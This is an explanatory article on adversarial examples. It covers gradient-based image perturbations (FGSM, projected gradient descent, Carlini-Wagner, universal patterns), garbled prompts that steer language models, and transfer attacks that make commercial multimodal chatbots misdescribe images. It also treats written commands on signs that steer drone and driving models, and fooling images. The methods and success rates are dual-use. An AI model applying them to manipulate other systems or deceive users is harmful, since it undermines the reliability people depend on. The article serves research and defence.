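# Inputs that look meaningless to people but control machine-learning models

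## What counts as a meaningless input that controls a model

Some images, objects and strings of text mean nothing relevant to a person but still determine what a machine-learning model outputs. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example if someone built or altered it to make the model give a wrong output or one that person chose. They have made adversarial examples for image classifiers, face recognition, speech transcription, spam filters, malware detectors and chatbots. Much of the interest comes from security, because an attacker can use these inputs against a working system. Adversarial examples also show that a model can respond to details in a picture or text that people overlook or ignore.

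These inputs can be images, physical objects or text. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made an invisible change to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labeled the animal a gibbon. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" by adding a few black and white stickers that a passer-by would take for graffiti. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found a garbled string, beginning "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics", that makes the language model Pythia-6.9B continue with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

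### Three senses of "looks like noise"

The word "noise" means something different in each of these cases. In the panda photograph, only the perturbation, the change added to the ordinary picture, is meaningless. It would look like colored static if it were amplified and printed alone, but people can't see it in the photograph because no pixel changes by more than a small limit, usually written as epsilon (ε). Goodfellow and colleagues set epsilon to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as an input at a very small mathematical distance from a natural one, so close that the two can look identical.

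A driver can see the stickers and knows that they have no bearing on what the sign means. Eykholt and colleagues shaped them like graffiti because most people expect graffiti on street signs and ignore it. They made the change visible partly because a camera may not register a very faint one. Limits on the size of a perturbation have little point here because, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out, somebody who wants to deface a sign can use stickers or scratches as large as they like.

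The garbled string looks meaningless as a whole and contains no ordinary sentence that a reader could recover. Rakotonirina and colleagues call such strings autoprompts. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, call theirs evil twins, and Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, call theirs LM Babel. All of these are unreadable prompts, meaning strings that people cannot make sense of but that have a predictable effect on a language model.

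Most of these kinds of input occur in both pictures and text. A fooling image, which people see as static or an abstract pattern but a classifier confidently assigns to some class, is meaningless as a whole, like the unreadable prompt. The spurious prompt, a readable passage that has nothing to do with the task but still changes how the model performs it, is the text equivalent of the stickers. The invisible change has no close equivalent in text, because readers can see when a word has been changed, apart from tricks with lookalike or hidden characters.

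In text, meaninglessness is also a matter of degree. Melamed and colleagues started from the request "Name two ways to aerate soil" and arrived at "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which keeps two of the original words intact. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), the instructions for generating one family of prompts require 65% to 90% of the tokens to be pure gibberish. The rest is the minimum English needed to tell the model to answer the question and in what format. Both examples are unreadable without being pure noise, and it takes experiments to find out which parts affect the model.

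Signs that carry readable instructions fall outside the definition, because a person can see what they ask for and the model's mistake is to follow them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed written commands in front of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and which the team had set to steer simulated drones and cars. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a study of driving and drone systems, shows the same weakness in an edited street scene, where a model misinterpreted an advertisement and output a right turn. But the boundary is not always clear. When Burbano and colleagues showed a driving model a sign with the word "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, the model correctly output a decision to stop. After a slight change to the sign's colors, with the same wording, it output a decision to go. The command was readable,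 but the decision changed because of a detail that a person would have thought irrelevant.

### From pixels to class probabilities

A digital color image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers from 0 to 255 that give the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for classifiers, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. Raising one of them from 120 to 121 changes the amount of that color by less than half a percent of the range. No viewer would notice, but the model uses the new number in its calculation.

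A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer produces one score, s, for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

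pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for ostrich. The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier outputs "panda" with a confidence of 67%. Confidence here means only the probability that the classifier gives to the class it chooses. The probabilities of the available classes add up to one, so the classifier gives each class a probability even when the picture shows nothing.

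The weights come from training on labeled pictures. Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the desired output and high when it does not. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. At a probability of 90% this loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Training also needs the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the loss changes when each part of the calculation changes slightly. The training program holds the pictures fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

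An attacker can make an adversarial example with the gradient method used to train models. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a classifier whose output is 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture produces a tiny change in those percentages, and the gradient shows which changes make "cat" more probable. The attacker then makes a small change of that kind to the picture.

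### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Unreadable prompts look strange partly because they can join tokens that people wouldn't put together. One string found by Rakotonirina and colleagues ends in "lossJulies", which no one would write, though all its pieces are in the model's vocabulary. The model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers, and its layers transform these vectors much as the layers of an image classifier transform pixel values. The model then produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

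In this respect a language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and the notion of loss carries over. To get the probability of a whole continuation, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer as a whole has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1. Rakotonirina and colleagues fixed a target sentence with tokens t₁ to tₘ and looked for ten prompt tokens, p₁ to p₁₀, that make this loss as low as possible:

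−log P(t₁, …, tₘ | p₁, …, p₁₀)

A string can control a model by reproducing the whole range of answers a normal prompt would get, as well as by forcing a particular sentence. Melamed and colleagues searched for strings that reproduce this range and measured success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the string "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" scored 4.4. The language model GPT-4, given a hundred of the answers and asked to guess the prompt, produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This fluent question scored 16.3, a worse match by this measure than the garbled string.

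Searching for these inputs is easier with pictures than with text. A search can brighten or darken pixels slightly, thousands of times, following the gradient at each step. Text changes by whole tokens, so there is no small step from "soil" to "star". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, too many to try, and the gradient only hints at which swaps might help. Ashwinee Panda, a researcher at the University of Maryland who has attacked chatbots with altered pictures, told Communications of the ACM, for *When Images Fool AI Models*, that finding the right words is harder than changing a few pixels.

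### What the searcher needs to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For the searches described here, access to the weights usually matters most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Some services return probabilities, so an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the probabilities change. Others return only the chosen class, which most small changes don't alter. Even with only the class, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

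An attacker can also avoid querying the target almost entirely. In the procedure OpenAI describes, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradient to make adversarial examples, and submits those to the target. This works because inputs found with one model tend to work on others, which is called transfer. Unreadable prompts also transfer, but unevenly. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts they had optimized on the open model Vicuna to other models of the time, and had GPT-4 grade how faithfully each response answered the original request. Gemini Pro earned the top grade on 75 of the prompts and Claude 3 Haiku on 36.

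### The discovery of 2013

Researchers learned early that adversarial examples transfer between deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with a different problem, the meaning of a network's individual units. A unit is one of the numbers that a layer passes on. Earlier researchers had collected the pictures that produced the highest values in a given unit, found that the pictures had something in common, and concluded that the unit stood for that feature. Szegedy's group did the same with random mixtures of units and got groups of pictures that were just as coherent, which suggested that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures.

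They then turned to how stable a network's output is. One would expect a network that recognizes a picture to recognize every picture very close to it, and random noise seemed to bear this out. The group tested the expectation by searching for the exceptions. For a picture x and a wrong class l of their choice, they looked for a perturbation r that minimizes

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while every pixel of x + r stays within the range of valid colors. The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pulls the output toward the wrong class, and the constant c sets the balance between them. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that uses gradients, and repeated it with different values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced class l. It worked on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, altered to fool the image classifier AlexNet, the network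 labeled every picture "ostrich", and a person could hardly tell the altered versions from the originals.

The effect of these perturbations depended on their specific pattern. The classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right when random noise made them barely readable to people, but it got none right with the calculated perturbations, which were many times weaker.

The group also tested the altered digits on networks it had not used to create them. Many of the digits fooled networks with different numbers of layers and units. To see whether the training data explained this, the group split the 60,000 training images in half and trained networks on separate halves. Altered digits made for a network trained on one half still caused errors in networks trained on the other, though considerably fewer than in the original network. Networks with no training images in common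 must therefore share some weaknesses, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to the peculiarities of one network or one training set.

The paper gave adversarial examples their name, and in 2024 it was runner-up for the first test-of-time award of the machine-learning conference ICLR, as NYU Courant reported in *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the first work on attacking machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed how to get spam past the simple linear filters of the day, and calls it a misconception that the field began with the later paper. NIST traces a forerunner to 1988, and credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with discovering the gradient-based search independently in 2013. Szegedy's group added the demonstration that attacks work on deep image networks, with changes too small to see.

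Their results raised two questions, which researchers have since also asked about road signs, pure static and garbled text. How can anyone find such an input among the enormous number of possible images and strings? And why does a model respond so strongly to an input in which a person sees nothing, or nothing that matters?

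## How small changes to an image are computed

Szegedy's group made its first perturbations with a general-purpose optimizer that had to run several times for every picture. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one calculation per picture is often enough. Most later methods repeat or adapt that calculation, including those researchers tried on commercial chatbots in 2026.

### The fast gradient sign method

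The attacker starts with a picture x, its correct class y and a limit ε on how far any input value may move. The goal is to raise the loss as much as possible within that limit. For a small change r, the loss changes by roughly the sum of every gradient entry times the change in the corresponding input:

loss(x + r, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

Each term contains only one input, so the attacker can choose the changes separately. Where gᵢ is positive, raising the input by the full ε adds the most to the loss. Where gᵢ is negative, lowering the input by the full ε does. The attacker therefore needs only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, and gets the altered picture x′ from one formula:

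x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the image. The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. As long as the approximation holds, no other change within the limit raises the loss more.

In the panda example, GoogLeNet labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added the sign pattern at ε = 0.007, and the network labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labeled the pattern on its own "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence.

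The famous panda figure doesn't show that saving the altered image as an ordinary file would erase the perturbation. The group changed the decimal numbers that go into the network, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Later attacks avoided this problem by rounding every pixel to a whole number before testing the result.

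Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how often the method works. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used pixel values from 0 to 1 and set ε to 0.25. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, another maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

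### Why random noise of the same size does so little

A simple linear classifier shows why the signs matter so much. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "panda" and a negative one "gibbon". Let the inputs run from 0 to 1, every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one input by ε moves the score by about 0.0003, which has no practical effect.

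An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one. All the tiny contributions then push the score in the same direction, and they add up to

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down. About half the contributions push the score up and half push it down, so most of them cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, which here is 388, and the score moves by

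388 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

In a two-class model of this kind, a score of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence in "panda". Typical random noise might reduce that to 99.2%. The aligned perturbation changes every input by the same amount as the noise does, but it takes the score to about −42, which corresponds to near-certainty that the animal is a gibbon. Random noise would have to change each pixel by about 3,100 levels to move the score by 47, and a pixel has only 256 levels.

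Goodfellow and colleagues state that with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the aligned perturbation moves the score by εmn. This effect grows with n even though the limit ε stays the same. They also tested a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25.

The group argued that the same thing happens in a deep network, even though it is not linear as a whole, because designers choose parts that are easy to train, and such parts are close enough to linear. Carlini and Wagner (2016) later found some support for this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. As they moved in a straight line from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version, the score of the wrong class rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. Researchers still disagree about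 whether linearity explains the whole effect.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only near the picture where the attacker computed it, so a single large step may not change the loss as expected. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The error rate stayed in that range as ε rose from 2 to 32 levels, a sixteenfold increase in the allowed change.

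The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this method, called projected gradient descent, in detail. Its objective is the same as before, the highest loss that any perturbation within ε can produce. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a random picture within ε of the original.
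2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection. Values outside the range of valid colors also go back into range.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

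xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y)))

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, so a pixel value of 120 can range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125 and 127, then stops at 128 because 129 is over the limit. If the sign of the gradient changes after that, the value moves back down. The one-step method cannot make this correction.

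The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so a search that climbs from one starting point might end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The searches ended at perturbations that were far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. A picture therefore has many different perturbations that do about equal damage, and an attacker can find one from almost any start. The group conjectured that no other method that relies only on gradients would find much more damaging ones, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

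The extra steps matter most against a network trained to resist such attacks. The group's resistant CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% with the one-step method and to 45.8% with 20 steps. A developer who tested only the one-step method would have overestimated the network's resistance by about ten percentage points. Projected gradient descent has since become the standard test for defenses, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

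### Targeted attacks

The methods so far push a classifier away from the correct class and accept whatever wrong answer results. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer t in advance. The simplest version reverses the sign in the formula and lowers the loss for t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t))

Changing an image in a single step rarely makes a model output a class the attacker has chosen. When Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with randomly picked target classes, the one-step method succeeded on 2% of the images and the iterated version on 99%.

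Their own attack succeeded every time and needed smaller changes. It looks for the smallest perturbation r that does the job, by minimizing

‖r‖ + c · f(x + r)

This resembles the objective of Szegedy's group, but f replaces the loss and c multiplies it. f measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. The attack searches for the smallest c with which it succeeds. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, the attack needed changes of about one level out of 255 to produce a wrong answer, and between two and three levels to produce the class hardest to reach. Changing only the last bit of each pixel value could make Inception v3 misclassify a picture. These results account for rounding pixel values to whole numbers, so they hold for real image files.

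Carlini and Wagner compute f from the scores and leave out the softmax, which let their attack defeat a well-known defense called defensive distillation. The defense's designers had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the network's scores roughly a hundred times larger. The softmax then gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, and some of the older attacks failed because they needed that gradient. The scores themselves still had a usable gradient, and the new attack used it to find perturbations that worked on 100% of pictures.

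### One pattern for most images

All these methods compute a new perturbation for every picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one pattern v that works on nearly all pictures. The pattern must stay within a size limit, and adding it must change the classifier's answer for at least a chosen share of pictures.

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the model's answer for a picture, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would change the answer, adds this to the pattern and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. It repeats this over the whole set until the pattern works on enough of the pictures.

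The group computed the patterns from 10,000 training pictures, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 levels, and tested them on 50,000 pictures that the algorithm had not used. Adding the pattern changed the label of 78% to 94% of these pictures, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 pictures still changed more than 30% of the labels, even though many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no picture among those 500.

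On the network CaffeNet, a universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while random patterns of the same overall size changed 10%. To find out why one pattern works on so many pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many pictures, computed the smallest perturbation that would change each one's label, and compared the directions of these perturbations. The directions overlapped much more than random ones would. A random mixture of the 100 most common directions changed 38% of labels without being optimized. Different pictures therefore share many of the directions in which a small change alters the label, and the algorithm finds a combination that works on most pictures.

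The patterns also worked on networks other than the ones they were computed on. The pattern for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks. GoogLeNet's pattern changed fewer, between 39% and 46%.

### Searching without the model's weights

*Prior Convictions* (2018) studies how a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs alone. Estimating a single gradient by changing one input at a time takes more than 150,000 queries for a picture with 150,528 inputs, and an iterated attack needs a new gradient at each step. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many inputs at once, which gives a rougher estimate. The linear example suggests why a rough estimate can be enough. If only 60% of the signs are right, the score still moves by about 9, compared with 0.12 for random signs.

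Transfer needs no queries during the search, but its success depends on which two models are involved. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) measured this using adversarial examples made on one version of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with captions by representing both as vectors in the same space. The examples disrupted the search for the right caption in 83.5% of cases on another version of CLIP and in 32.0% on ALBEF, a different kind of vision-language model. Transfer was also asymmetric, so an attack that works from one model to another may not work in the opposite direction.

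Models that make mistakes on the same adversarial example often agree on the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to make adversarial examples, then tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This agreement helps an attacker who wants a particular answer from a model whose weights are secret.

### Pixel attacks on current multimodal models

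Chatbots that accept pictures are multimodal models. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which a language model processes together with the text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so researchers who want to attack these models with small perturbations usually compute the perturbations on open encoders and rely on them to transfer to the secret models.

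Perturbations computed with plain projected gradient descent do not transfer reliably to other models. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) used this method to make models less certain of each next word, which can lead to incoherent or false descriptions. The attack worked on open models whose weights the researchers had. When the size of the perturbation was not limited, the images also caused GPT-5.1 and several other closed models to describe things that were not there, but perturbations kept within small limits did not transfer to the closed models.

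More successful attacks use a different objective. The attacker adjusts a source picture, such as a panda, until its embeddings resemble those of a target picture, such as a dog. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, did this with three CLIP encoders at once, in 300 steps and with changes limited to 16 levels out of 255. They tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on 15 multimodal models. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o judged the model's description of the altered picture similar enough to its description of the target. The attack succeeded for 44.5% of pairs on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6.

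Much of the success came from using several encoders. When Yuan and colleagues used only one, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on the Gemini model and 23% on the Claude model. A perturbation computed on a single encoder tends to depend on that encoder's peculiarities, so one that works on three is more likely to work on a fourth. Turning on the models' reasoning modes changed the rates by less than three percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the perturbation corrupting the visual information before any reasoning starts.

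Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested newer models in August 2026, again with 1,000 pairs and a limit of 16 levels. During the search they also varied the brightness and color balance of the picture, so that the perturbation would not depend on one exact set of pixel values. They compared their attack with two earlier ones:

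| Model | Success rate | Better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

These rates depend on the attack as well as the model. On GPT-5.4, Jia's group succeeded for 67.2% of pairs, while Yuan's group had reached 44.5% under the same pixel limit. A low rate may only mean that nobody has found a better attack yet.

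Newer models are not consistently safer. The attack by Jia and colleagues did somewhat worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

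The threshold for success is also fairly low. Jia and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they take to mean that both descriptions have the same main subject. The details can still differ, and the average similarity on the GPT-5.6 models was only about 0.5. However, accidental matches were rare on closed models, where four older, weaker attacks that Yuan and colleagues tried succeeded for at most 1% of pairs. The same attacks succeeded for 9% to 16% of pairs on the open model Gemma 3 27B, so some of the 28% that the stronger attack achieved on Gemma may be accidental.

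In one successful attack from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers altered a photograph of a panda and submitted it to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. All three described it as a dog. The same models described an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings.

Universal patterns also work on closed models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that pushes arbitrary pictures toward one chosen subject. On pictures not used in the search, its success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0.

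Simple processing of the picture offers partial protection. Jia and colleagues tested six defenses on six commercial models, with 100 pairs for each model. Their attack succeeded for 85.5% of pairs without protection and for 80.3% after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighborhood, lowered the success rate to 60.5%. The most effective defense, DISCO, which uses a trained model to clean the picture, lowered it to 58.7%.

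## Images of pure noise that classifiers accept

The attacks described so far start with a photograph and change it slightly. A search can also start with random static and end with an image that people still can't recognize. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called these "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and made many that classifiers labeled as lions, starfish or handwritten digits, often with more than 99% confidence. They had hoped the search would produce recognizable pictures instead.

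### Evolved static and evolved patterns

Most of the images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities and no gradient:

1. Start with random images and keep the best one found so far for each class.
2. Pick one of the stored images and change some of it at random.
3. Run the classifier on the result. If any class gets a higher probability than its stored image has, the new image takes that place.
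4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of generations.

The group ran two versions of the algorithm. In one, every pixel value changes independently, so the images look like television static. In the other, the algorithm evolves a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its color. One change to the formula affects the whole picture, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures by hand, so the method can produce them.

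The classifiers were LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes, the search still found static that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. AlexNet was about as confident in its labels for the patterns as in its labels for real photographs, where its median confidence was 86.7% when it labeled them correctly.

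The patterns are related to the labels the classifier gives them. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. A person who knows the label can often see where it comes from, but would not have guessed it. The search only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not the whole object. Many of the images repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that such networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of an object, since dozens of copies of one part should make a picture look less like the object.

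The group also made fooling images with gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of a chosen class until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were again unrecognizable. Adding terms to the objective that favored smoother images made the results easier to recognize but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence.

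Some of the evolved patterns transferred to other networks. A second copy of AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same label to about 64% of them. About 20% transferred between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. When the search used the averaged outputs of three networks, it still found images for 231 classes with at least 90% confidence.

### Adding a class for fooling images

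Training digit classifiers on fooling images did not prevent new ones from being found. Nguyen and colleagues added patterned fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network, and searched for fooling images again. For the digits, they did this for 15 rounds, until a quarter of the training images belonged to the extra class. The images found by searching against the last network still received a median confidence of 99.15%.

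The same remedy worked much better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling images, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognize the style of the image generator. When the group tested it on 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 in the fooling class. These tests used only patterned images, so we cannot tell from them how the retrained network would have handled static or images made by gradient ascent.

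The researchers' main explanation was that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including parts that contain no training pictures. The region it assigns to "starfish" may therefore be far larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy. An image deep inside the larger region can get a very high probability of being a starfish without resembling any picture of one.

### Measuring the region that a class occupies

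In March 2026, three researchers tried to measure these regions. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. ("Manifold" usually means a smooth surface, which this set need not be.) To draw a sample from it, they began with an image of random static, in which every value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and moved it repeatedly along the gradient:

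x ← clip(x + α · ∇ₓ log P(class | x))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. The search stops when the probability passes the threshold. Unlike projected gradient descent, the search does not limit how far the image may move. The researchers collected up to a million such samples and asked how many dimensions the collection has.

Their main measure was the participation ratio. It starts from the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

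PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If a cloud of points in a room spreads equally in all three directions, with variances of 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 12²/48 = 3. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, with variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 10²/81.5, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. The ratio therefore measures how many directions the samples vary substantially in.

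A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three values each). For a network with standard training, the perceptual manifold had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. On CLIP, with 150,528 dimensions, descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" gave participation ratios of more than 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The samples all looked like noise. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave a similar result, although no photograph corresponds to such a string.

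The researchers call this gap exponential misalignment because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension had only two settings, 10 dimensions would give 1,024 images and 3,060 would give about 10⁹²¹.

Each class can extend in nearly every direction of image space without taking up most of its volume, much as thin roots can run through a whole pot of soil. The probabilities add up to one, so no image can have more than 90% for two classes at once. The ten CIFAR-10 sets therefore cannot overlap, and on average each can hold at most a tenth of all images. The researchers measured only the sets' dimension, which is a poor substitute for volume.

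### Why such a set would lie close to every picture

The proposed explanation of adversarial examples follows from this geometry. If the "cat" set extends in nearly all directions, any picture, including a photograph of a truck, should be close to an image in that set, so an attacker would need only a small perturbation to reach it.

The researchers illustrated the argument with a toy model. They replaced the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions, with half-widths r₁ to r_d, and lies in an image space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

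(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})², where R = √((r₁² + … + r_d²)/d)

The 6 comes from the random positions of the image and the ellipsoid's center. Each coordinate of either one has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between their coordinates averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so nothing reduces that difference there. The second term covers the other d directions and vanishes if the ellipsoid is wide enough.

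For CIFAR-10, a set with 10 dimensions gives a first term of 3,062/6, or about 510. That is a typical change of 104 levels out of 255 when spread over 3,072 values. A set with 3,060 dimensions gives 12/6 = 2, or about 6.5 levels, which is slightly below the limit of 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues used for their attacks on CIFAR-10.

If the hypothesis is right, networks that resist attacks better should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and the search should have to travel farther to reach a manifold of lower dimension. The researchers tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures a network still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy ranged from 0% for one network to above 70% for some.

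Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random static was close to zero for the manifolds with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. The toy formula cannot give a squared distance above 512 for pictures of this size, so it describes the trend better than the values. The measured distances are upper limits, because the search may miss the nearest member of the set.

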